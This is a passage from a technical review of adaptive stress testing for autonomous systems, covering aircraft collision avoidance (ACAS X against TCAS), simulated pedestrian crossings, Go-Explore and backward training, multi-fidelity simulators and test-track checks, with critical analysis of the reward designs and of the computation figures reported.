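As in the earlier tests, the counts do not measure accident risk, because they depend on what 3,000 iterations could find and how the reward ranked it. Almost all of the 54,000 paths contained no near mid-air collision, and if the event reward was small, some of the near mid-air collisions that the search found may have ranked below the ten best paths. The sampled rates in the first table are much better evidence than these counts that ACAS X is safer overall, and DAST adds examples of encounters in which it is not safer.

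### An advisory that arrives too late

In one encounter, one aircraft was climbing towards another that was descending, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both pilots to level off. At 70 feet per second, an aircraft covers 350 feet during the pilot's 5-second delay and about 300 more while it levels off at the prescribed acceleration. The two aircraft therefore needed about 1,300 feet of vertical separation when the advisories appeared, and they had less.

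The aircraft therefore crossed in altitude. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the same directions, telling the pilot who had been descending to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft were now heading back towards each other, and a near mid-air collision followed 40 seconds into the encounter. In the TCAS simulation, neither pilot received an advisory, and there was no near mid-air collision.

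Lee and colleagues attribute this to ACAS X's tendency to alert late, which is also one reason it gives fewer unnecessary alerts. The explanation is incomplete for this encounter, because TCAS gave no alert. An earlier advisory might have prevented the failure, but giving no advisory would also have prevented it, and the stronger advisories after the crossing made the situation worse.

ACAS X was more clearly late in another encounter, in which one aircraft flew roughly straight and level while the other turned and climbed at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X told the climbing pilot to level off, but too late to prevent a near mid-air collision at 45 seconds. TCAS resolved the encounter by alerting both pilots earlier. Lee and colleagues judged all 28 failures to be very rare in real operations and again left it to the designers to decide whether earlier alerts would be worth the extra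 disruption.

A third ACAS X failure involved only turns. Lee and colleagues could not explain the aircraft's starting positions and doubted that aircraft would normally reach them. The path likelihood does not account for how likely the starting positions are.

### Three crossings in altitude

In one TCAS failure, two aircraft were flying almost straight at each other at nearly the same altitude. One of them changed its vertical rate 17 seconds into the encounter. TCAS issued its first advisories just as the aircraft were crossing in altitude, so by the time the pilots responded, the advisories were bringing them closer together. TCAS reversed the advisories, but the pilots followed the old ones for 3 more seconds, and the aircraft crossed a second time. When the pilots then followed the reversed advisories, the aircraft crossed a third time, and a near mid-air collision occurred 40 seconds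 into the encounter.

Because of the delays, each TCAS instruction suited the aircraft's positions before their latest crossing. ACAS X avoided this by telling the pilots to cross slightly earlier and never changing the instruction.

Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain the difference. A collision avoidance system has to estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitude reports, which come in steps of 25 feet, so a recent change in the rate takes time to show. The filter ACAS X uses for this estimate is more sophisticated than the one in TCAS and has less error and lag. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running TCAS with the newer filter.

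Three of the four published TCAS failures involve an advisory that TCAS later reversed, and in the sampled encounters ACAS X reverses its advisories about half as often as TCAS. The agreement between the published failures and the sampled encounters makes it more likely that reversals are a real weakness of TCAS rather than an artifact of the search. The published ACAS X failures mostly involve fast climbs, descents or turns that left too little time after a late advisory.

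### Comparing versions of the same software

Lee and colleagues also proposed using DAST for regression testing, which checks that a new version of a program has not broken something that worked before. Differential testing, which compares how two or more versions behave on the same inputs, is widespread in ordinary software engineering. *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI* (2024) describes regression testing as the most common form of differential testing, since older versions are usually the only alternatives available.

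The usual regression testing techniques work poorly for autonomous systems. Engineers often rerun only the tests near the code they changed, which assumes that a change has only local effects. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for robots and vehicles, and that their tests take too many resources to run in large batches.

One method that takes less computation is to replay recordings of real drives. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) describes an updated traffic light detector that processes the camera images from an old drive. If the old version detected a red light and the new one detects green, engineers have a potential fault to examine. Both versions process the same images, so the problem of diverging disturbances does not arise. However, a recording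 cannot show what would have happened if the car had driven on.

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoMagic, a method that searches simulations for the situations in which two versions of a driving system differ most. They tested it on Interfuser, a driving system that runs in the Carla simulator. It is often unclear what a car should do in a given situation, so they check how its behaviour changes when the situation changes. For example, a car should slow down when fog reduces visibility. CoCoMagic runs both versions in clear weather and in fog, measures how far each departs from this expectation, and searches for situations where these departures differ most.

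CoCoMagic has no disturbance model. It starts from scenarios recorded in earlier runs and subtracts points for moving too far from them, so closeness to the recorded scenarios plays the role that likelihood plays in DAST. This is easier to set up, but it cannot show which of two failures is more probable. Yousefizadeh and colleagues report that their method found more distinct and severe differences than the simpler searches they compared it with. They also argue that testing each version separately is inadequate, because a severe failure in one version does not show whether the update caused it. Lee and colleagues gave much the same reason for searching both simulators at once.

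After engineers repair a failure, they need to know whether a later update brings it back. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a failure that another tool has found in driving software and generates variations that preserve its cause. Engineers can rerun these variations after each update to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. They could do the same with a path from AST, but replaying its seeds alone would be unreliable, because a new version can change the state and therefore the disturbances that the seeds produce.

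The aircraft work continued with the simpler search, which looks for failures in one system without comparing it with another. At a conference in January 2022, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues presented *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, which tested ACAS sXu, a version for small drones. They replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found that this improved performance significantly. They also used a smaller separation to define a failure, with two drones less than 50 feet apart horizontally and 15 feet vertically.

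## A car approaching a pedestrian crossing

In 2018, Koren and colleagues moved adaptive stress testing from aircraft to cars. They also wanted to compare two solvers, the tree search from the ACAS X work and a neural network, so they chose the simplest representative scene they could: a single car approaching a pedestrian crossing on an empty two-lane road.

### The car and the pedestrians

The system under test was a modified Intelligent Driver Model. The standard model keeps a car at its desired speed, here 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second), unless it is following a slower vehicle. Koren and colleagues made it treat the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. A pedestrian crossing the road has almost no speed along it, so the car stops at the crossing.

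The car received noisy measurements of each pedestrian's position and velocity, which a simple filter smoothed. At every step, the solver set six numbers per pedestrian: two components of acceleration, two errors in the measured position and two in the measured velocity. In the disturbance model, each number has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1, except sideways acceleration, which has variance 0.01. An average pedestrian therefore walks in a straight line at a steady speed, whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's movements could depend on the car's position and on whether the pedestrian is paying attention.

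They ran three scenarios, in which every pedestrian starts at 1.4 metres per second:

- In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane.
- In scenario 2, one pedestrian starts 4 metres from it.
- In scenario 3, two pedestrians start on opposite sides, 2 and 5 metres from it, and walk towards each other.

Any collision counted as a failure. If a run reached 100 steps without one, the solver lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the closest pedestrian at the end. At every step before the end, it also lost points for unusual disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) later dropped the distance penalty.

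### Tree search against a neural network

Koren and colleagues measured computation by counting simulator steps, which took most of the computing time. Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios.

| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, tree search, sensor noise set to 0 | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
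| 1 | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −104 | −52 |

They write that the network converged in less than 1 percent of the steps that the tree search required. The table supports this for scenario 1 (0.16 percent) and scenario 3 (0.06 percent), but the figure for scenario 2 is 43 percent.

Each tree search total is also the average number of steps over 100 separate searches, multiplied by 100. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the results. They mention no such multiplication for the network, although training a network depends on random numbers too. A single tree search took an average of 4.91 million steps in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Compared with one search, the network used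 16 percent as many steps in scenario 1 and 6 percent in scenario 3, but 43 times as many in scenario 2.

Another difference favours the tree search, whose count stops at the first collision, well before the algorithm has settled on a path, while the network's count evidently runs until training has converged. The study therefore gives good evidence that the network needed less computation in the two harder scenarios, but the factors of several hundred or more come largely from the multiplication.

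### One seed for two pedestrians

The tree search chose one seed per step, so with two pedestrians each seed determined twelve numbers. Suppose one seed in 100 moves the second pedestrian usefully towards the car, and one in 100 leaves the first pedestrian almost undisturbed. Only one seed in 10,000 does both. When the search finds a good movement for the second pedestrian, it cannot keep that movement and change the first pedestrian's separately.

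The paths for scenario 3 show this. The car hits only the second pedestrian, so the first should do as little as possible. In the tree search's path, the first pedestrian walks on for a while and then accelerates hard towards the far side. In the network's path, the first pedestrian turns slightly at the start and then walks steadily. The network can do this because it outputs a separate average for each of the twelve numbers. Using a separate seed for each pedestrian would also remove the coupling, but the tree would then have more choices to explore.

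The same coupling affects the sensor noise even when there is only one pedestrian. Four of the six numbers that a seed determines are measurement errors, and a random draw never sets them all to 0. Small errors at every step add up over a long run, and in scenario 1 they account for 60 points of the 69-point difference between the two solvers.

The network's nearly noise-free paths are more likely than the tree search's in that they have a higher probability density, but they are less typical. Each disturbance consists of six normally distributed numbers, and an ordinary one lowers the score by about 1.2 points under the reward that Koren and colleagues used. An uneventful run of 100 steps therefore scores about −120, close to the tree search's −131 in scenario 1. A path with no sensor errors scores better, although no real sensor gives perfect readings for several seconds.

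### Distance in place of likelihood

At each step before the end of a run, the reward was −log(1 + M) instead of the log density of the disturbance. M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average, in standard deviations, taking all its components together. For a single gust of wind in the earlier example, M is the size of the gust.

Over a single step, this reward ranks disturbances in the same order as the density, because both fall as M rises. The rankings differ when the reward is summed over several steps. The next table scores three ways for the gusts to sum to 6. The middle column uses −M, which Koren and Kochenderfer adopted a year later. The last column uses −M²/2, which is the log density of a normal distribution, up to a constant.

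| Gusts | −log(1 + M) | −M | −M²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | −3.30 | −6 | −6 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −3.18 | −6 | −7 |
| 6, 0, 0 | −1.95 | −6 | −18 |

Under the reward from 2018, a single gust of 6 scores higher than three gusts of 2, although its density is about 160,000 times lower. This is because the logarithm makes the penalty for each further unit of deviation smaller. Raising a gust from 0 to 1 lowers the reward by 0.69, but raising it from 5 to 6 lowers it by only 0.15. The same changes lower the true log density by 0.5 and 5.5. With −M as the reward, all three paths score the same.

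The 2018 reward can be higher for a pedestrian path that is much less likely. Suppose a collision requires the pedestrian to be 1 metre further along after 3 seconds than a steady walk would take them, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Under the disturbance model, the most likely way to get there is to accelerate at about 0.32 metres per second squared at first and then gradually less. The 2018 reward for this path is about −12. The reward for a single jolt of 3.3 metres per second squared in the first step, followed by a steady walk, is −2.4, although the probability density of that path is more than 10²¹ times lower.

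The network's path in scenario 3, one early turn followed by a steady walk, fits this bias. This is weak evidence, though, because an early push has more time to move a pedestrian and would be a good choice under a correct reward too.

The substitution also weakens the claim that the network found more likely failures than the tree search. In scenario 1, the network scored −62 and the tree search −71 with the noise removed, but these scores don't show which path has the higher density, since one large disturbance can score better than many small ones. Scenario 2 is clearer because a total of −1.7 allows at most one disturbance of about 4.5 standard deviations, with nothing unusual in the rest of the run.

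Squaring the distance would have fixed the problem and kept the score independent of the units. In their 2020 summary of the method, Koren and colleagues recommend a step reward proportional to the log probability. They use the log density for the pole on a cart and the log probability for ACAS X, but still list the Mahalanobis distance for the crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), which uses the same crossing, describes the distance as "related to the log probability". This is correct for a single disturbance, but it does not justify summing the distances.

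### What the search showed about the car

Scenario 2 exposed a fault in the driving model, which reacted only to people already in the road. In Koren and colleagues' 2020 account of the crossing, the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second, so it arrives after about 3.1 seconds. In that time, a pedestrian who starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane walks 4.4 metres and ends up in front of the car, without any unusual disturbance.

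If the lane is 3.7 metres wide, the pedestrian steps into it after about 1.5 seconds, when the car is about 18 metres away. To stop in that distance, the car must immediately brake at 3.5 metres per second squared. Braking from 35 metres away would require a rate of only 1.8. Koren and colleagues recommend extending the model's sensing range beyond the kerb.

They had described this weakness before presenting any results, and they say they aimed to provoke bad driving from a simple model rather than to build a safe one. The finding shows that the search can locate a known fault, but it is weak evidence that the search can find rare failures, because a pedestrian who behaves exactly as expected triggers this one. A single tree search needed only 18,500 steps on average to find it, the equivalent of 185 full-length runs. Direct Monte Carlo sampling might have found it just as quickly, but they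 did not test this.

Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3, and they proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

### One solver for many starting positions

The 2018 solvers each worked from a single starting position. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer trained one network to cover a range of starting positions.

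Their network receives the starting conditions and the previous disturbance at every step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, so it does not need the simulator's state. Each training run begins from a random start, with the car 26.25 to 43.75 metres from the crossing and travelling at 8.34 to 13.96 metres per second. The pedestrian's speed is between 0 and 2 metres per second, and their position varies by 2 metres along the road and 4 metres across it.

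For comparison, Koren and Kochenderfer cut each of these five ranges in half, which gave 32 boxes, and ran a separate solver from the midpoint of each box. Cutting each range into thirds would have required 243 solvers.

| Solver | Boxes with a collision | Average reward of the collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, one per box | 21 | −192.92 | −145.80 |
| Network from 2018, one per box | 29 | −229.80 | −139.38 |
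| Network with memory, one per box | 30 | −236.25 | −125.51 |
| Single general network, tested at midpoints | 25 | −148.48 | −98.85 |
| Single general network, best start in each box | 32 | −133.86 | −91.67 |

The last row is not a fair comparison because Koren and Kochenderfer tried many starts within each box and kept the best result, while the separate solvers used only the midpoint. At the midpoints, the general network found collisions in fewer boxes than either kind of separate network. Its average reward was much better, but the averages are hard to compare because they cover different sets of collisions. A solver that fails in the hardest boxes leaves them out of its average.

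The general network's best reward is stronger evidence, because its most likely failure did not start from any of the 32 midpoints and so no solver restricted to them could have found it. The general network also settled after about 100 training rounds, while the separate networks were still improving after 500. However, the number of simulation steps in a round is unclear. The article gives 500,000 steps per round but also 1,000 runs of at most 50 steps, which would be at most 50,000.

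The step reward in this study was −M, so the rewards in the table do not rank paths by density. As in the ACAS X tests, the reward also ignores how common each start is. A search over all starts therefore tends towards positions where an ordinary pedestrian and the car are already on a collision course, as in scenario 2. Finding these positions is useful if they are common in traffic, and adding the log density of the start to the reward would account for how common they are.

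### Driving tests in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) groups AST with other ways to search for dangerous traffic situations, such as importance sampling, trained adversaries and fuzzing, which repeatedly mutates test cases. Several recent methods train an adversary much as Koren and colleagues did, but measure plausibility differently or don't measure it.

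Newer evidence on the efficiency of reinforcement learning is mixed. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a simulated vehicle to make other vehicles crash into each other while staying safe itself, and compared this with cross-entropy sampling. On a single lane, sampling caused about 528 failures in 1,000 simulations and learning about 104. On a highway with several lanes, learning caused more failures, 155 to 118. But each simulation took 7.2 seconds with learning and 2.2 with sampling, so sampling still found about 2.5 times as many failures per hour. Chang and colleagues also say that learning found more realistic failures, but the differences in their measure of realism are smaller than the variation between repeated trials.

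Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) handle starting conditions differently from Koren and Kochenderfer in *Dynasto*. They first train an adversary on a simulated two-lane highway, where it can change lanes, speed up, slow down or hold its course. They then use a genetic algorithm to vary the starting positions, lanes and speeds of the runs that ended in a collision, and replay the adversary's recorded actions while the car under test reacts to the new situation. This method found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than the trained adversary alone, with the same number of simulations.

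Humeniuk and colleagues use rules instead of a disturbance model. The rules discard collisions in which the adversary cut in or braked too close to the other car. A collision that passes them earns the same bonus however unusual the manoeuvre was. The rules also depend on a formula for the safe distance, which assumes that the software reacts within 0.2 seconds and that both cars brake equally hard. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the formula gives 11 metres, or 0.37 seconds of travel, so the rules can accept a lane change that many drivers would call reckless.

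Tree search is also still in use. Li, Deng and Sun (2026) present the method in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* as a development of AST. They simulated traffic in four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong and searched for the steering and acceleration of one vehicle that would lead to a collision. Their reward penalizes harsh acceleration, sharp turns, drifting out of the lane and poor safety margins. With these penalties, 85 percent of searches produced a collision, compared with 75.6 percent without them. They report that the penalties shifted the vehicle's actions mostly to hard braking, which they consider closer to how real collisions happen. The reward has no term for likelihood, so it does not measure how often drivers brake that hard and cannot rank two collisions by probability.

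*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applies AST to planners built on large language models. The search alters the prompts that describe the planner's situation, and these changes play the same role as the sensor errors at the crossing.

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) simulated a zebra crossing with a model of how people perceive an approaching car and decide when to cross. They generated 100 pedestrians with different walking and reaction characteristics. For each one, they ran 60 simulations to find the pedestrian arrival time, between 6 and 18 seconds before the car reached the crossing, that left the smallest time gap between pedestrian and car. If the gap was under 1.5 seconds, they used the case to tune the distance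 at which the car starts an emergency stop. Dangerous encounters occurred only with some pedestrians and only under some conditions.

Wang and colleagues search only over when the encounter begins, and leave the pedestrian's movements to the model. This rules out pedestrians who steer themselves into the car, as in scenario 1, but it also leaves the rare movement that causes a crash out of the search. The model also behaves differently in each run, so the smallest gap in 60 runs may reflect an unlucky run rather than a dangerous moment to cross.

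A human-like pedestrian model could also supply AST's disturbance model. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026), a neural network learns by reinforcement learning to cross roads among 35 to 45 vehicles that the simulator does not make yield to pedestrians. Such a network assigns a probability density to each movement, given what the pedestrian can observe. If an AST solver used that density instead of the fixed normal distribution from 2018, stepping in front of a nearby car would count as less likely than stepping into an empty road. However, the network learns to cross well under human limitations, so testers would still need to check its densities against how often real pedestrians make each movement.

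## The crossing without a distance signal, and a more detailed simulator

The solvers at the pedestrian crossing in 2018 used miss distance to guide their search, but some failures have no such measure. For example, a planning program either freezes or keeps running, and testers may have no number that shows how close an ordinary run came to freezing.

Without a miss distance, the returns of runs that do not fail differ only in how likely their disturbances were, which steers the solver away from failures. The gusts 0, 0, 0 have the highest return of any that cause no failure, so a neural network trained on these runs learns to produce weaker wind. If it halved the spread of its gusts, the chance that their sum reaches 6 would fall from one run in 3,800 to about one in 470 billion.

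Researchers in reinforcement learning call this a hard-exploration problem. They often study it with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach the first reward. Random play reaches that reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018). The paper illustrates the difficulty with a walk along a cliff. At each position, one move leads onward and the other over the edge, and the only reward is at the far end. With 20 positions, a random walker needs on the order of 2²⁰ steps, about a million, to reach the reward.

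### Remember, return, explore

Go-Explore is an algorithm for problems of this kind. Its developers, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), argue in *First return, then explore* that earlier methods explore badly because they lose track of promising states they have reached. They also argue that these methods make random moves on the way back to such states, so they often fail to get there.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of "cells". Each cell groups similar states and stores the best known route to them. The algorithm repeats four steps:

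1. It picks a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. It returns to that cell without any random moves, for example by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there, usually with random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive and replaces old routes with better ones.

Suppose the archive contains a vehicle that has drifted 4 units after two gusts. One random gust from there causes a failure about once in 44 tries, while a run from the beginning fails once in 3,800.

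In games, a little noise can ruin a memorised route, so a second phase trains a neural network to follow the best routes reliably. On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained networks averaged 43,791 points, against a previous best of 11,618.

AST suits this approach because a fixed sequence of disturbances always leads to the same state. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted the first version of the algorithm, from *Go-Explore* (2019), to the pedestrian crossing. They wanted to keep the simulator a black box, so they labelled each cell with the step number and the rounded disturbance at that step instead of using the simulator's state. They returned to a cell by replaying the disturbances that had led to it. The algorithm chose cells by combining an estimate of each cell's value with a bonus for cells it had rarely chosen or visited.

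These labels weaken the archive. The gust sequences 2, 2 and 0, 2 both end with a gust of 2 at the second step, so they share a cell, although the vehicle has drifted 4 units in the first and 2 in the second. If the archive ranks the two sequences by the reward collected so far, it keeps 0, 2, which is more likely, and discards 2, 2, which is closer to failure. Labels based on the drift would keep both, but the solver would need to read the simulator's state.

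### Three versions of the crossing

Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and a neural network on three versions of the crossing. Each run lasted up to five simulated seconds.

| Version | Pedestrian's distance from the lane centre | Distance signal | Steps | Solvers that found a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 m | Yes | 50 | All three |
| Medium | 6 m | No | 50 | Tree search and Go-Explore |
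| Hard | 6 m | No | 100 | Go-Explore |

In the easy version, an average pedestrian walks into the car's path, so the best possible score is 0. The neural network came closest to that score and Go-Explore did worst. In the medium version, the network found no collisions, and tree search found collisions that were more likely than those Go-Explore found.

The hard version uses the same scene as the medium one, with steps of 0.05 seconds instead of 0.1. Koren and Kochenderfer attribute its difficulty to the longer sequence of decisions. Tree search tries many options at the first few steps and chooses the rest at random, while Go-Explore can resume from any step. But shorter steps also make random pushes cancel out more. If a pedestrian's acceleration changes at random at every step, halving the step length reduces the typical change in speed after five seconds by about 29 percent. Random exploration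 therefore moves the pedestrian less in the hard version, apart from any effect of the longer sequence.

The comparison shows which solver found a collision fastest when each had only 100 rounds with a batch size of 500. If the batches count simulator steps, that is 50,000 steps, or 500 full-length runs of the hard version. The network in the 2018 study needed at least 800,000 steps, even with a distance signal. Tree search and Go-Explore drew their random disturbances uniformly from the allowed range, which makes extreme movements as common as ordinary ones. Koren and Kochenderfer did not test how often uniform sampling alone would have caused a collision.

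They then refined every collision with the backward algorithm, a training method by Salimans and Chen that starts at the end of one successful example. On the cliff, the learner begins one move from the reward and quickly finds the right move. Its starting point then moves back one position at a time, so it has only one new move to learn at each stage. With 20 positions, this cuts training from about a million steps to a few hundred. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player trained this way on a single demonstration that scored 71,500 points reached 74,500, although training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

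At the crossing, the backward algorithm improved the likelihood of every collision it started from. In the medium version, tree search followed by this refinement gave the best result. But the refinement used batches ten times as large as those in the original search, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

### Danger labelled by people

Another way to guide the search is to ask people which situations look dangerous. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, tried this on a simulated three-lane highway, where a neural network drove one car by choosing among five actions, such as braking or changing lanes. The solver chose among the same five actions for each of the eight nearest vehicles, giving 390,625 combinations per step. Du and Driggs-Campbell argue that a likelihood for such choices is often unavailable,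 because the actions have no numerical average and the drivers react to each other.

People labelled states from earlier simulations as dangerous or safe, and a second neural network learned to predict the labels. Its prediction replaced the likelihood in the AST reward. When the prediction was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance from the tested car to the vehicle ahead. The method still used tree search from an ordinary starting state.

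Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the results with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses in traffic. In one starting configuration, the median share of unsafe moments in a failing run rose from 21 percent with the distance measure alone to 32 percent with the labels. Their other test counted moments that people labelled dangerous, and it is less convincing because the search had optimised for those labels. The distance measure may be a weak baseline, because its reward as printed grows with the gap to the vehicle ahead, which would favour safe following.

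The method finds crashes in which the tested car misbehaves more, which can help engineers. But it no longer searches for the most likely failure. Because it rewards dangerous moments at every step, a long series of near misses before a crash can score higher than a short, plausible accident.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

Even a well-guided search needs thousands of runs, which can require too much computation in a simulator that renders camera images and runs the complete driving software. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) therefore first searched a simulator that needed less computation, then used each failure as a demonstration for the backward algorithm in a detailed simulator.

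In the gust example, suppose the vehicle fails at a drift of 6 in the simpler simulator, but the detailed one includes more tyre grip and the vehicle fails there only at 6.5, so three gusts of 2 no longer cause a failure. Training starts after the first two gusts, at a drift of 4, where a single gust of at least 2.5 causes a failure. A random gust is that strong about once in 160 tries, while random runs from the beginning would fail about once in 11,400. Training then moves back to a drift of 2, where the network learns to divide the remaining 4.5 between two gusts. From the beginning, the most likely failure is three gusts of about 2.17.

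Salimans and Chen moved the starting point back only when at least 20 percent of runs matched the demonstration. Koren and colleagues relaxed this rule, starting 10 steps before the end and moving back 4 steps whenever a batch of runs contained a failure. If a set number of training rounds produced no failures, they moved back anyway, and after five such moves in a row they rejected the demonstration as an artefact of the less detailed simulator. Most rejections should take little computation, because runs that start near the end are short.

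They tested four pairs of simulators on a version of the crossing in which the car starts 45 or 55 metres away. The table shows how many steps each method needed to find its first collision.

| What the cheap simulator leaves out | Direct search in the detailed simulator | First search in the cheap simulator | Backward training in the detailed simulator, new network | Backward training, network from the cheap search |
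|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short time steps (0.5 s instead of 0.1 s) | 44,800 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Precision (values rounded to one decimal place) | 46,800 | 57,200 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| The filter that smooths sensor readings | 44,800 | 112,000 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| A simulated laser scanner and the software that interprets it | 135,000 | 100,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

The simulators in the last pair differ most, and this pair shows the largest saving. The search took 4.7 percent of the detailed steps that a direct search needed. Even the disturbances differ, because the solver controls six numbers in the less detailed simulator and three in the detailed one, so a network trained in one does not fit the other. Koren and colleagues kept the pedestrian's movements from the demonstration and set the sensor noise to 0.

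These percentages leave out the steps run in the less detailed simulator. In the third pair, a new network saves 26,200 steps in the detailed simulator but first needs 112,000 steps in the less detailed one. This saves time only if a less detailed step takes less than about 23 percent as long as a detailed one.

Reusing the network from the search in the less detailed simulator was faster in every case where the table includes it, but Koren and colleagues saw other cases in which the reused network found no failure and a new one did. They suspect that the first search had narrowed the network's range of disturbances too far for it to explore. They recommend trying the old network first, then a new one if the old one finds no failure.

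They also ran the method in DriveSim, NVIDIA's detailed driving simulator, with the same simple driving model as the system under test. After 265,450 steps in the less detailed simulator, they found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours, or about 9 seconds per step. At that speed, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four and a half days, and they did not run one.

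The first collision found is not necessarily a likely one. The final rewards for the first three pairs lie between −730 and −820. If these rewards add up distances from the average disturbance, as in the earlier crossing studies by Koren and Kochenderfer, an ordinary run of 50 steps would score about −118, and the collisions would be more than six times as far from normal behaviour. Koren and colleagues report that backward training found more likely collisions than direct search in every pair. The rewards are consistent with this, but in one pair the difference is only −815.8 against −819.3. The study shows a faster way to reach a first failure, but further training would be needed to make that failure plausible.

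### Failures that exist only in the detailed simulator

A demonstration from the simpler simulator also narrows the second search. Suppose the detailed simulator includes a sudden loss of grip in any gust of 3 or more. The most likely failure is then a single gust of 3 with no other wind, which has about 13 times the probability density of the sequence 2.17, 2.17, 2.17. Training that starts from the end of the demonstration 2, 2, 2 would probably miss it.

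Koren and colleagues accept that the method can miss failures with no close counterpart in the less detailed simulator. They consider this a serious flaw for estimating the total probability of failure, but a minor one for finding a likely and instructive example. That is reasonable if engineers want something to repair. The flaw matters more if they use the likelihood of the failure they find as an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure.

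Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, pass information in both directions between a simpler simulator and a detailed one. Their solver returns to the simpler simulator when it meets unfamiliar situations, and it uses what it learns in the detailed one to correct its model of the simpler one. At the end, it discards any failure that could not happen in the detailed simulator. They tested it on a 4-by-4 grid where an adversary tries to intercept a simple robot, and the simpler simulator ignores puddles that slow both of them down. Early in the search, the solver found about six times as many failures per sample as a search in the detailed simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared as both searches converged. Such a small grid is weak evidence that the solver would work on driving software, and Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their method does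 not yet handle continuous movement.

Testers can also choose how much computation the first simulator should use. *SAVME* (2023) notes that simulators often have dozens of settings for their level of detail. Testing a car without cameras, for example, does not require realistic images. The method learns suitable settings by comparing the adjustable simulator with a detailed one treated as ground truth.

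### Failures on a test track

Even the most detailed simulator is a model. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked simulated failures with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Apollo. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

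About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. Fremont and colleagues chose two of the unsafe tests and five safe ones, rebuilt them on a test track with a pedestrian dummy, and ran each several times.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
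| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

A split this uneven between simulated failures and safe tests would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time, so the simulation predicted danger. But with eight runs, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be between about 25 and 90 percent.

The real runs also varied widely. One safe test had a minimum distance of 4.8 metres in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 metres on the track. The unsafe runs had different causes. In the run with the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Most of the others came from poor planning, with the car alternating between yielding and driving on.

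This variation matters because AST tends to return failures that only just happen, like the gusts 2, 2, 2, and a small difference on the track can prevent them. One safe run is not enough to dismiss a simulated failure, so testers should also try disturbances close to the original path. Track time limits how many they can try, since Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and 10 to 15 minutes for each run.

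Checking perception failures against recorded data takes less work. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, describe a simulated failure as a short program and search a labelled collection of real sensor data for scenes that match it. If the software also fails on the matching scenes, the failure is not just a result of artificial images. The check requires a recording of such a scene, which is less likely to exist for rare failures.

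### A few expensive tests, guided by many cheap ones

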